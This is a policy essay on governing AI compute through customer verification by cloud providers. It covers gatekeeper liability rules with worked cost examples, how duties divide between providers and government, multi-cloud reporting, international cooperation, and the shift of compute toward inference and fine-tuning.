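One objection to customer verification is that knowing who a customer is gives a regulator very little information about whether the customer's work is dangerous. Suppose a company owned by two British engineers rents 40,000 chips. Its file might look the same whether it was building a weather model or a model that could help design a virus. The regulator can check whether the company has broken rules before, but a new company has no history.

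Verification isn't a safety test, as the objection says, but Egan and Heim answer that it makes other rules enforceable. A government can't fine a developer, demand a report from it or deny it a licence without knowing who the developer is. This is a good answer, but it means that much of the check's value depends on rules that may not exist.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system that could halt training above a compute limit, with customer checks as one part of it. They likewise argue that without clear rules "verification has no benchmark", because nobody can say what would count as a violation. One can accept this argument without wanting to halt training.

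Some of the six uses would still work in a country with no special rules for AI developers. Sanctions and criminal law would apply, and courts could assign liability after an accident. Officials could ask a large customer what it was doing, though the customer might refuse to answer. But a provider couldn't demand proof of a notification that no law required, and a regulator would have no mandatory reports to compare with the provider's records.

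In a country without rules on frontier AI, most of the remaining uses of verified identities need a light check on many customers. Expensive investigations of the few largest customers are least useful there, except for enforcing export controls, because those are the customers that frontier AI rules would cover. New York's RAISE Act will soon produce some reports that could be checked against providers' records, but the state would presumably need a separate legal power to obtain those records.

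Building the system before the rules exist still has some value. Egan and Heim point out that a government with customer checks in place could restrict access quickly once it identified a risk. Starting from nothing can be slow, as the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal shows. If a dangerous model appeared before the rules were ready, a list of large customers and a tested way to contact their providers could save months.

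The value of verified identities depends on how likely the government is to use them. A government that never intends to regulate frontier developers would gain little from investigating them in detail. If it does plan to regulate them, it should probably require notice of large training runs at the same time as it introduces customer checks, so that providers have something specific to check.

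## Why a private provider should act as gatekeeper

Most proposals make the cloud provider investigate its own customers and hold it responsible if it does this badly. That needs some justification, because the provider may be penalized for something a customer did. A government could instead investigate large compute customers itself. It could make anyone who wants 30,000 chips register with a public agency, and the provider would only have to ask for proof of registration.

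The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy discusses whether a business, such as a landlord, phone company or credit card company, should be held responsible for crimes customers commit using its services. Few people would make a phone company pay for a fraud just because the fraudster made calls, but banks can face large penalties for failing to check their customers. Legal scholars have tried to work out when this kind of responsibility makes sense.

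### Kraakman's conditions

According to *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers*, Kurt Lewin introduced the term "gatekeeper" in 1947 to describe the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the dinner table. In law, a gatekeeper is a private party that can prevent another's misconduct by withholding a service the other needs. An accountant, for example, can stop a company from selling shares to the public by refusing to approve its false accounts. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) called the legal responsibility of such parties "gatekeeper liability."

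Kraakman argued that gatekeeper liability makes sense under four conditions:

1. The penalties that a government can realistically impose on wrongdoers don't deter serious misconduct.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent the misconduct.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, even if wrongdoers look for another supplier.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

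Tuch (2017) argues in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeeper liability supplements the liability of wrongdoers, so it is worth having only if the two together deter misconduct at lower cost than other arrangements would. Tuch thinks this is very hard to prove to sceptical policymakers.

### Do cloud providers meet the conditions?

Direct penalties work fairly well on a company like Google, which has a lot of money to lose and managers whom a court can reach. If New York's fines are too small for such a company, the state can raise them without involving any cloud firm. Other customers are harder to punish. A start-up couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and a foreign group that rents through a front company may keep its assets where American courts can't collect them. An AI agent acting alone isn't a legal person, so it can't be fined. The condition that direct penalties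 are inadequate is therefore met for these customers but mostly not for the best-known developers.

The condition about **private incentives** holds because providers have too little reason of their own to verify customers. A provider already wants to know whether a customer can pay, but it has little commercial reason to turn away a disguised buyer that pays on time. If that buyer's model later harms people, most of them will have no connection to the provider. A scandal would hurt the provider's reputation, but the provider would bear only a small part of the total harm. In 2023 Egan and Heim noted that US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI compute.

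*Foundations For Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) makes a similar argument about online platforms such as Amazon and Facebook. American courts and legislators have largely shielded these platforms from liability for what their users do, partly because they expected market incentives to be enough. Spier and Van Loo reply with three points that also apply to compute providers: platforms profit from bad actors, much of the harm falls on people outside the platform, and many wrongdoers can't pay damages.

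Spier and Van Loo also argue that platforms can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm. This is less true of compute providers, because they usually can't see a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues point out that compute providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material. But a provider can sometimes recognise an illegal image by comparing it with known ones, whereas it can't tell from a training run who owns the customer.

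Cloud providers only partly meet the condition of **reliable prevention**, because a customer cut off by one provider can try another. If each provider independently has an 80 percent chance of catching a disguised buyer, a buyer who tries five providers has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of being accepted by at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because all five would see the same weaknesses in the buyer's story. It would fall further if the first provider to catch the buyer warned the others.

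Several gatekeepers may also know different things about the same rental. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a Virginia Law Review article, Tuch describes the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a business deal as "an interlocking web of protection". In a compute rental, a reseller might know the client, the landlord might know who signed the lease, and the cloud provider might know how many chips the client uses. Tuch suggests encouraging gatekeepers on the same transaction to work together, because what each one knows may not be enough to raise suspicion.

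**Detection at a reasonable cost** is possible for honest customers, who hand over their documents when asked. It is much harder for front companies, and some misconduct is also hard to define. A restricted company that rents too many chips breaks a fairly clear export rule, but a provider can't detect "dangerous training" unless a law defines it. So this condition also partly holds, and the liability rule determines how far.

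### One disguised buyer under four liability rules

Suppose a provider receives an order to rent 30,000 chips for 100 days, worth $144 million in revenue and $36 million in profit. The customer is a company with proper papers. One in 200 such customers is a front for a blacklisted group, and each front that gets through causes $2 billion of harm. The provider could look the company up in a register, which costs almost nothing but never exposes a front; do a full check, which costs $100,000 and exposes half of them; or do a deep investigation, with site visits and an intelligence report, which costs $1 million and exposes 80 percent. All these numbers except the rent are invented to show how the rules differ.

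**Strict liability** makes the provider pay for the harm even if it was careful. If we ignore the small profit it loses by turning away front companies, its expected cost per order is as follows.

| What the provider does | Cost of checking | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks in the register | Almost nothing | $10 million | $10 million |
| Full check | $0.1 million | $5 million | $5.1 million |
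| Deep investigation | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |

The provider chooses the deep investigation and accepts the order if it finds nothing, because the expected profit is much larger than the expected cost. The extra $900,000 is worth spending if the harm from a front exceeds $600 million.

If the harm were larger, at $100 billion, the same rule would leave the provider with expected damages of $100 million even after a deep investigation. The provider would lose money on the order unless it raised the price by about 45 percent, so it would probably refuse all customers of this kind, even though 199 out of 200 of them are harmless.

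Strict liability, which can make a rich provider too cautious, might make a small one too careless. A provider with assets of $500 million can't lose more than that, whatever the harm. A full check then costs it $1.35 million in total and a deep investigation $1.5 million, so it chooses the full check, which is the less careful option.

Even customers that the provider accepts would pay more. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that gatekeepers raise their prices to cover their expected liability. The higher price may drive away honest clients, while wrongdoers stay because they expect to gain more from the service. If half the harmless customers in the example left and all the fronts stayed, fronts would make up about one customer in 100 instead of one in 200. The expected damages per order would double, and the provider might raise its price again.

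This effect seems quite likely for compute, because a harmless start-up can compare prices from many providers, while a company that can't legally buy good chips has fewer choices. Hamdani also notes that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor clients, which counteracts the effect. The liability rule works better when checks are good enough to identify front companies than when providers mainly respond by charging everyone more.

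A law could reduce the damages a provider owes while keeping liability strict. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers*, Partnoy proposed a modified form of strict liability for financial markets, in which gatekeepers would agree by contract to pay a percentage of the damages, with a legal minimum. If a front caused $20 billion of harm and the provider's share was 5 percent, it would owe $1 billion. That would still make the deep investigation worthwhile, but the provider's expected cost per order would fall from $21 million under full liability to $2 million, so it would have much less reason to refuse the customer.

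Spier and Van Loo likewise think that the danger of discouraging useful activity should affect the liability standard and the level of damages, not whether platforms are liable at all. This seems better than full immunity, but somebody still has to estimate the harm, which is difficult when the harm is a possible catastrophe or an advantage to a foreign military. An export violation may have no victim who could sue, so the government would have to set the amount itself.

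Under a **negligence** rule, the provider pays for harm only if it was less careful than a court considers reasonable. If the court expects a full check, the provider spends $100,000 on one and owes nothing when a front passes the check. It has no reason to pay for a deep investigation, even though this would prevent another $3 million of harm per order on average. If the court expects a deep investigation, the provider does one, as it would under strict liability, but doesn't have to pay for the harm caused by fronts it still misses.

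A negligence standard should lead to fewer refusals if providers know what care courts will expect. They probably won't at first, because courts have not decided many such cases. After a disaster, a judge may also think warning signs were more obvious than they were. A provider that fears this might refuse any customer with a complicated ownership structure, including ordinary investment funds and joint ventures.

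**Knowledge-based liability** makes the provider pay only if it knew that the customer was a front. In its simplest form, this is a poor rule for a checkpoint because the provider can avoid liability by not asking questions. A provider that cares only about its liability would do just the register search, which costs almost nothing and reveals nothing. A deep investigation might even hurt the provider by producing an email that proves it had doubts.

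The remote access rule tries to prevent this with a presumption, which WilmerHale describes, that treats missing customer information as knowledge of a violation. But the presumption is better at finding customers who refuse to answer than those who lie well, so a front that gives a complete and plausible false answer may still pass, while a harmless company that has promised its clients confidentiality might not.

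**A safe harbour** protects the provider from liability if it completes a list of checks. If the list is the full check, the provider spends $100,000 and then serves the customer without worrying about a lawsuit. It has little reason to refuse harmless customers whose documents are complete, but it also has no reason to look further, so half the front companies get through. That share may rise once front companies learn what is on the list and can prepare for it.

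A safe harbour could also protect providers that report suspicions. Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, based on money-laundering rules, that would require gatekeepers to report suspected wrongdoing by clients and would give gatekeepers immunity when they do. One advantage is that gatekeepers would have to act early, before they became too attached to the client. But it is hard to decide how much the immunity should cover.

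Broad immunity would let the provider report its suspicions on day 10 and keep collecting $1.44 million a day until the government responded. If the immunity were narrow, the report might be used against the provider, since one that admits to noticing warning signs may have to investigate more thoroughly than one that noticed nothing. Tuch raises both problems for underwriters, the banks that help companies sell shares, but still supports the proposal.

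For compute, a safe harbour combined with a negligence standard seems best. Completing the listed checks would protect the provider unless it ignored specific facts that a reasonable provider would have followed up. For instance, complete incorporation papers would not protect a provider that ignored the fact that the front's deposit came from the blacklisted group's own bank account. After a report, the provider could keep its protection for a fixed period, say ten days, while the government decided whether to intervene. This approach would miss some skilful fronts, but providers would know fairly well what they had to do, and harmless customers could prepare the right documents in advance.

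### When the provider depends on the customer

Gatekeepers often earn their money from the clients they are supposed to check, a conflict of interest that accountants faced long before cloud providers did. The conflict is particularly serious in compute because a few customers are so large. DayOne, a data center operator in Malaysia, would lose 69 percent of its revenue if it refused its largest customer.

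The law professor John Coffee proposed making financial gatekeepers act as insurers, with their liability capped at a multiple of the highest annual revenue they had recently received from the client. This would reduce the conflict of interest because the maximum payment would grow with the client's importance. Suppose a compute provider under this rule keeps 25 percent of a suspicious customer's revenue as profit and sees a 10 percent chance of having to pay the full amount. If the multiple is 2.5, the expected payment is also 25 percent of revenue, so with any higher multiple, keeping the customer for a year is not worthwhile, whatever the customer's size.

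However, a provider might not be able to pay. If one customer supplies 69 percent of its revenue, damages of 2.5 times that customer's annual payments would come to about 1.7 times the provider's total annual revenue. If payment would bankrupt the provider, a larger multiple won't deter it any further. Damages therefore work worst for the providers that depend most on a single customer, and a government would have to examine those providers' customer files itself or require an independent auditor to do so.

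An investment such as Amazon's in Anthropic adds to the conflict of interest. The conflict matters most if Amazon has to decide whether Anthropic's explanation for an unexpected training run is convincing, or whether to interrupt the run. Someone without a stake in either company should make that decision, or at least review it.

Spier and Van Loo distinguish between a platform that fails to stop someone else's harmful conduct and one that causes the harm itself. They set the second case aside as ordinary direct liability, and they place a platform that amplifies a third party's misconduct somewhere in between. The same distinction applies to compute providers. If DeepMind trains a dangerous model on Google's chips, Google is the developer and can be held responsible without a theory of gatekeepers. A provider that designs a cluster for a customer it partly owns might also fall in between,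 though ordinary investment probably isn't enough to make it responsible for everything the customer does.

A provider can also benefit from being too strict. Google and SpaceX both rent chips to Anthropic and compete with it in AI models. Either could delay a rival with a long series of questions about ownership or safety, while claiming to be a responsible gatekeeper. Heim and colleagues mention that competition authorities in the US and UK had already opened inquiries over the close links between cloud and AI companies. They expect provider duties to have only a limited effect on competition because so few companies would be covered. But those few include companies that compete directly with their customers, so rules should also limit what a provider may ask and how long it may take.

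### What a reasonable cost would be

Customer checks would likely cost compute providers far less than financial-crime compliance costs banks. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, but they serve millions of people and have to monitor their payments. Compute providers would probably have to check no more than 1,000 large customers a year. At $100,000 each, full checks on 1,000 customers would cost $100 million, or about a quarter of 1 percent of the banking figure. Deep investigations at $1 million each would cost $1 billion, or about 2.5 percent of it.

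If providers also had 10 million small accounts and spent $10 checking each one, the total would rise by $100 million, as much as the full checks on all the large customers would cost. So $40.7 billion isn't a good estimate for a scheme limited to large customers, but it is a fair warning of how much a scheme can cost when it covers everyone and includes continuous monitoring.

Checks would also cost small providers more per customer, because every provider needs trained staff, software and legal advice before it checks anyone. If this costs $5 million a year, a provider with 100 large customers spends $50,000 on each, while one with two spends $2.5 million on each. Small providers might decide not to serve large AI customers, which would leave more of the market to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Small providers could avoid this by sharing a checking service, if the liability rule let them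 rely on the service's checks.

Whether a cost is reasonable depends on its size and on what it prevents. In the example, a full check exposes a front in one order out of 400, so exposing each front costs $40 million. That is good value if a front causes $2 billion of harm and can't rent elsewhere. If half the exposed fronts find another provider, preventing each rental costs $80 million. If it is also true that only one customer in 2,000 is a front, instead of one in 200, that cost rises to $800 million. Nobody knows the true proportion, so claims that the checks are worth their cost are mostly guesses.

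Refusals could cost the provider far more than the checks. Suppose it turns away 5 percent of harmless customers because they can't answer a question or something looks odd. Full checks on 200 orders would then lead it to refuse about ten harmless customers and expose an average of 0.5 fronts. If the chips stood idle after those refusals, the provider would lose $360 million in profit, compared with the $20 million it spent on checking, so it would have good reason to resolve doubtful cases carefully.

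When chips are scarce, a provider that refuses a customer can rent the chips to the next one in the queue and lose almost nothing. A start-up that is refused may lose a year or go out of business, but the provider doesn't bear that loss. This is a serious weakness in using private companies as gatekeepers, because they have too little incentive to stop harmful customers and may also have too little to keep harmless ones. Banks have responded similarly to money-laundering rules, withdrawing from whole markets, including some in the Caribbean, instead of assessing each customer.

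A law could require a provider that refuses a large customer to give a reason and let the customer supply missing documents. It could also let a provider ask the government about a doubtful case and protect the provider if the government raised no objection. These measures would help a start-up with an unusual but innocent ownership structure, but they would do less for a customer whose provider quoted a very high price or said it had no chips available.

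## Dividing the work between providers and government

A compute provider deals with the customer directly and measures how much computing power the customer uses. A government has passport and tax records, intelligence reports and the power to compel answers. A good check needs something from both, so any scheme has to divide the work between them. That division affects how much the government learns and how soon.

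### Nine tasks

| Task | Who should lead | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Government | Providers gain from a threshold that exempts their own customers |
| Defining high-risk profiles | Government | It knows which organisations it is worried about |
| Collecting documents | Provider | The customer wants the chips and is already talking to the sales team |
| Verifying documents | Provider, with help from official records | The provider has the papers, but governments issued most of them |
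| Judging risk | Provider in ordinary cases, government in doubtful ones | The provider knows the order, while officials may have secret information |
| Reporting | Provider | It has the names and the figures |
| Deciding on refusal | Provider if it can't identify the customer, otherwise government | Banning an identified customer needs a legal basis and an appeal |
| Investigating | Government | It can issue subpoenas and ask foreign police for help |
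| Auditing providers | Government, or an auditor it appoints | Nobody should trust a provider's audit of itself |

Egan and Heim propose a similar division. They would also make each provider responsible for noticing when one company poses as several customers. They think providers probably do this already to enforce their terms of service.

The government needs outside help to set thresholds because private companies have the best information about training. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the threshold, using broad tests of model ability as a guide. If a new model matched the previous leader's scores with half the compute, for instance, the panel would have a reason to lower the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want regulators to be able to act on such advice quickly, as the European Commission can when it updates the AI Act's threshold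 without full approval from Parliament.

Verification is harder to assign. A provider can look up a company in a public register, but only the government that issued a passport can say for certain whether it is genuine. Governments could offer a service that returns yes or no when a provider submits a passport number. A similar US service could do little to confirm who owns an American company, because American companies no longer have to report their owners to FinCEN.

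Secret information creates a similar difficulty. An intelligence agency may know that a trading company in Dubai is a front for a foreign military, but it can't put the name in a profile that thousands of cloud employees will read. If providers sent the agency a list of their large customers, however, it could compare the list with its own files.

### One order under three designs

Suppose the unknown start-up from earlier sections asks a provider for 30,000 chips for 100 days, which would cost $144 million. In all three designs, the provider collects the start-up's documents and checks its owners.

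In the first design, the provider keeps the file and gives it to the government only in response to a legal demand. The start-up gets its chips as soon as it passes the checks, and the provider doesn't notify the government. Heim and colleagues mention a precedent in telecommunications, where some governments require companies to keep data on customers' activities for a set time.

If a former employee contacts the government on day 60 and the legal demand takes three weeks, officials read the file on day 81, when the training run is four-fifths complete. Without the tip, they might never have requested the file. This design is good for investigating an incident afterwards and intrudes least on innocent customers. But it gives almost no early warning, because the government must suspect something before it knows what to request.

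In the second design, the provider reports the order to the government. If the law requires reports on all large customers, an agency receives the start-up's name, owners and order size when the start-up signs the contract. Officials can call the company before training begins, but the order goes ahead unless they have and use the power to stop it. The reporting deadline matters a lot because a provider given the 30 days that banks normally get could legally report the start-up when 30 percent of its training run was over.

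If the law requires providers to report only suspicious customers, the agency will hear about a start-up whose funding looks odd but not one with well-known investors, even if both are training the same model. Reports based on suspicion are therefore useful for finding front companies but not for finding new frontier developers. They also encourage providers to report too much, since a provider may be penalized for failing to report a customer but seldom for reporting one unnecessarily. If reports are based on how much compute a customer uses, the provider can tell the customer about them, because they don't imply wrongdoing.

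In the third design, the government must approve the customer before the provider gives it access. The start-up sends an agency its ownership records, funding and plans. If the agency takes 60 days and the provider keeps the chips idle, the provider loses $86.4 million in rent, or 60 percent of the order's value. The provider would more likely rent the chips to someone else in the meantime, and the start-up would have to rejoin the queue for chips after its approval.

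Clearance is the only one of these designs that stops the order by default, so it needs a rule about which orders to refuse. That is manageable if officials only have to check whether a company has a Chinese parent. If the law only requires them to block "dangerous" training, they have enormous discretion over who may build AI, and they will be blamed for any accident they allowed but not for a useful model they prevented. A large company with lawyers in Washington would probably cope with this much better than the start-up.

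Private checks would still be necessary to confirm that the company using the chips is the one the government approved. Under its January 2026 policy on chip exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to grant a licence but requires the recipient to screen remote users.

It seems best to require reports on all large orders before access begins, and to require clearance only for customers that the law clearly defines as restricted. Providers could then file suspicion reports on smaller orders and on any changes after the contract is signed. This gives the government early warning without making every start-up wait for permission. A government that thought a single training run could cause a catastrophe might reasonably prefer clearance for every customer above the threshold, but it would first have to decide what counts as a safe application.

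### A customer spread over several clouds

Now suppose the start-up rents 7,500 chips from each of four providers. Each provider sees about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is a quarter of a 10^26 threshold and half of the 50 percent warning level. All four may monitor their own services perfectly and still miss that the customer's total has reached the threshold.

A customer may split its work across providers without meaning to hide anything. Anthropic rents from several clouds for ordinary business reasons, and no single provider knows how much compute it uses in total. Splitting a single training run across providers is technically awkward, but a customer can also run different stages of a project, or separate experiments, on different clouds.

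The simplest solution is for every provider to report to one agency, which adds up each customer's usage. This works only if providers start reporting well below the threshold. If they report everyone who uses more than 10 percent of it, a customer needs more than ten providers to cross the threshold without appearing in any report. The drawback is that the government would hold a database of many medium-sized AI companies, most of which will never come near the frontier.

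The agency also has to recognise that four reports concern the same customer. A shared tax number makes this easy. If the start-up used a different subsidiary for each cloud, the agency would have to match the owners instead, which is one reason for reports to name them.

Providers could also compare their customers directly. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. One version works as follows:

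1. Both providers convert each customer's tax number into another number, *h*, using the same public formula.
2. The first provider raises each of its numbers to a secret power, *a*, and sends the results to the second. The second does the same with its own list and its own secret power, *b*.
3. Each raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power. A customer on both lists now produces the same result twice, because (*h*^a)^b = (*h*^b)^a.

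The providers keep only the remainders after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work backwards and identify a rival's other customers.

This method finds shared customers but not how much computing power they use. Providers can use more elaborate forms of encrypted calculation to learn whether a customer's total crosses a threshold. The method also requires exact matches, so it has the same trouble with subsidiaries as the agency does. A dishonest provider could add every AI company it had heard of to its list to find out which ones rented from its rival. To prevent this, someone would have to certify that the entries were real customers.

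Antitrust authorities worry when competitors exchange information about customers, since it can help them divide up the market or avoid undercutting each other. Egan and Heim take some encouragement from cybersecurity, where the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a warning about malicious software usually reveals little about who buys what, while a list of Oracle's largest AI customers would help Amazon compete for their business.

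Egan and Heim therefore want official guidance or, if necessary, a law that protects this kind of sharing. Reporting to an agency mostly avoids the problem, because the providers don't need to learn anything about each other. The agency could tell each of the four providers to begin full checks on the start-up. Private set intersection seems more useful between providers in different countries, whose governments may not want to give each other customer lists.

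### How the state would police providers

The history of American bank reporting suggests that a legal duty can achieve very little without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied properly. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, bank reporting rose sharply.

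The sum was small for a big bank, so other banks were probably responding to the fact that the government had begun to punish anyone at all. This is only one episode, and compute providers might react differently. A $500,000 penalty would be about a third of 1 percent of the start-up's order. Egan and Heim recommend coaching providers that are trying to comply and making penalties for deliberate violations large enough to matter. Severe penalties for honest mistakes could make providers refuse too many customers, as liability in general could.

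Many bank customers also reacted to the 1985 penalty by structuring, which means splitting transactions to stay below the reporting threshold. Congress made this a crime. A compute law would probably need a similar offence for customers. Otherwise, a provider could be punished for missing a split order while the company that split it had done nothing illegal.

A regulator can punish a provider only if it finds out about the failure. Some tests are fairly cheap. An auditor can compare the provider's revenue with its customer files, because a company that paid $144 million should have a file. The auditor can also repeat the provider's checks on a random sample of files. If 20 of a provider's 200 files are bad, a sample of 20 has an 89 percent chance of including at least one. But if the provider has made a single illicit exception for a favoured customer, the chance of sampling that file is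 only 10 percent. The auditor should therefore check all the largest customers and sample the others.

Employees may know that a provider has made an exception for a customer long before an auditor does. In December 2022 Congress increased the financial rewards for people who report money-laundering violations, and Egan and Heim suggest rewards for reporting violations of compute rules too. Rewards seem particularly useful when a salesperson has been told not to ask who owns a customer, since the customer's file might look normal. If the reward were a share of the penalty, however, small penalties would give employees little reason to risk their careers.

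Egan and Heim would put the work in a new unit of the Commerce Department, with help from export-control officials, FinCEN, the government's standards institute and the Defense and State Departments. They worry that providers will understand the technology much better than the officials who supervise them, and that officials who depend on the industry for information may adopt its point of view. They therefore also want the unit to consult independent AI researchers and governments with experience of regulating AI, such as those in the EU.

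The unit needn't be large. If it received 1,000 reports a year and spent ten hours on each, it would need about six full-time staff. If it had to clear all 1,000 customers in advance, at 200 hours each, it would need about 110. The hours per case are guesses and exclude audits and investigations. For comparison, Egan and Heim say that the 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million, including money for 350 staff. Recruiting even six people who understand both AI clusters and shell companies may be harder than funding their positions.

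### The division in the remote access rule

Under the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the limit of 12 million units, defines the restricted companies and decides on licences, but leaves most of the questioning to data centers and their suppliers. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) concludes that customer verification at data centers is now "effectively mandatory", although BIS enforces it mainly through the sale of chips.

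The rule combines parts of all three designs. Suppose the start-up wants its 30,000 chips, all H100s, from a data center in Norway that is about to buy them. If the start-up is British and has no connection to a restricted company, the data center and the supplier keep records, which BIS sees only if it asks. If its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, BIS has to approve the order first, because it comes to about 475 million units, almost 40 times the limit. If the Shenzhen company uses the chips only for a recommender system, no licence is needed, but BIS receives a report with the company's name, the amount of compute and the checks performed.

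The data center might also refuse to say who the customer is, or might not know. Jones Day notes that in either case the unanswered question counts as a warning sign against the supplier. The data center therefore has to answer if it wants the hardware, and BIS doesn't have to send an inspector to Norway to find out.

This is an efficient way to get answers, but it leaves the supplier to judge whether its own client's answers are good enough. The supplier wants to make the sale and knows much less about the customer than the data center does. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may affect companies that finance foreign data centers, so a bank might also want to see the same records before it lends.

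BIS can do its own checks before it grants a licence and after a shipment arrives, according to the eCFR. If a buyer can't show what happened to the goods, or BIS can't find the buyer, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List until it is satisfied that the company is genuine. These checks are well suited to finding missing chips, but less suited to finding out who rents chips that are where they should be, unless the inspectors also examine the data center's customer files.

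The rule also only partly solves the several-clouds problem. BIS adds up a restricted company's access across linked data centers, but not across unconnected ones. If a Chinese company rented 500 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, each would provide 7.9 million units, which is below the limit, but the company would have 79 million in total. No supplier or data center can see this total, and BIS normally receives no report below the limit that would let it calculate the total itself.

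### Cooperation between countries

A customer that dislikes the checks in one country can try a provider in another, so Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. Foreign governments also have reasons to be wary of a purely American scheme. For instance, a German ministry that rents chips from an American cloud provider may not want the US government to receive a report about it.

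Egan and Heim recommend an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The Group of Seven, a forum of large advanced economies, founded FATF in 1989. FATF publishes a list of high-risk countries and 40 recommendations that member countries put into their own laws. It doesn't inspect banks itself. A separate network, the Egmont Group, lets 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information.

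An international compute body could agree on common definitions, so that a provider in Japan and one in France reported the same customer in the same way. Its members could also exchange reports about customers that rent in several countries. Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy, especially with Europe, which they say had roughly a quarter of the world's data centers, and with Japan. They think the threat of withholding American chips could be used to enforce the scheme, but they expect the scheme to work better if countries share its purpose.

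Agreeing on the purpose may be the hardest part. Almost every government says it opposes money laundering, and China belongs to FATF. China has no reason to join an organisation that would help the United States keep Chinese companies off advanced chips, though it might have reason to join one that identified dangerous training runs anywhere, including in America. A single body with both aims would probably attract only American allies, and even they disagree about how much trade with China to give up. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected Japan to care more about national security than about AI safety, and Britain to care most about limiting the burden on companies.

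The United States has begun to put pressure on other countries on its own. In the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. As with FATF's list, a whole country can suffer for weak supervision. But FATF's members judge each other against published standards they have all accepted, whereas here one government decides what counts as tolerating evasion. A country such as Malaysia could tighten its supervision of data centers and still not know whether it had done enough.

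## From training runs to inference and fine-tuning

Large customers rent chips to train models, run finished models, and adapt models that somebody else trained. A scheme that counts only training would miss the last two uses, but one that counts every use would reach many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

### Why the first proposals stopped at training

In a 2023 footnote, Egan and Heim put inference outside the scope of their scheme and suggested that overseeing it might later become a separate policy tool. Another footnote is less clear, since it includes "potential large scale deployment" in the paper's focus but leaves the question of inference compute unanswered. They were probably unsure, which was reasonable when a single training run largely determined what a model could do. A training run also suited customer checks because it was one big order from one company.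 A cluster running a finished model, by contrast, may be answering millions of people's questions about recipes and homework.

Governments mostly made the same choice. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them imposes a duty based on inference compute. Ansari thinks this matters more now because developers can get better results after training, by letting a model compute for longer or by building it into an agent with tools and a memory. They can also compress a model until it runs on consumer hardware, so the user needs no cloud provider.

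### What developers use compute for

Developers spend less than half of their research and development compute budget on the final training run, which produces the named model. They also pay for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data and training models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Denain and Wu found the same pattern at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments use chips less fully than a final run does, so the final run may account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

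This helps a provider that counts all the compute a customer uses, because it would notice a developer during the experiments, perhaps months before the final run. Under a law that counts only the operations used to train one model, the developer would go unnoticed at that stage.

Since 2024 developers have also put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Each attempt is inference, so a cluster doing this work spends much of its time running the model. A provider that looks for the steady pattern of an ordinary training run may not recognise reinforcement learning.

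*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a more ambitious version. A developer lets a model think for a long time about each problem, trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its final version had a rating of 5,185 when it could search through possible moves and 3,055 when it couldn't, which is still about the level of a human professional. Ord doesn't know whether this would work for language models, and the gains might level off quickly. If it did work, a company could greatly improve its models before anyone outside had used one, though its cloud provider would at least know how many chips the company was using.

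OpenAI's spending is consistent with a shift towards inference. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, the company spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion (31 percent of the total) on inference in 2024. In 2025, inference made up about half. The shift is less clear at Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion (40 percent) on inference in 2025, but less than a third of its compute costs in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. The estimates come from different methods, so small differences mean little. Still, inference seems to have become a major use of compute alongside training.

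Some work fits neither category. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A provider would classify this use as inference because the agents run a finished model, but the researchers presumably use them partly to help build the next one.

### Buying capability at run time

Ord's main concern is that a developer can make up for a smaller training run by spending more compute on each answer. He suggests a rule of thumb:

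effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute would therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26. Its training compute would be well below the threshold in New York's law, even though it would perform like a model well above that threshold.

The 0.7 is a rough average from early studies. Extra thinking helps most on tasks where someone can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Many methods also stop improving beyond a certain amount of compute, though OpenAI had already shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

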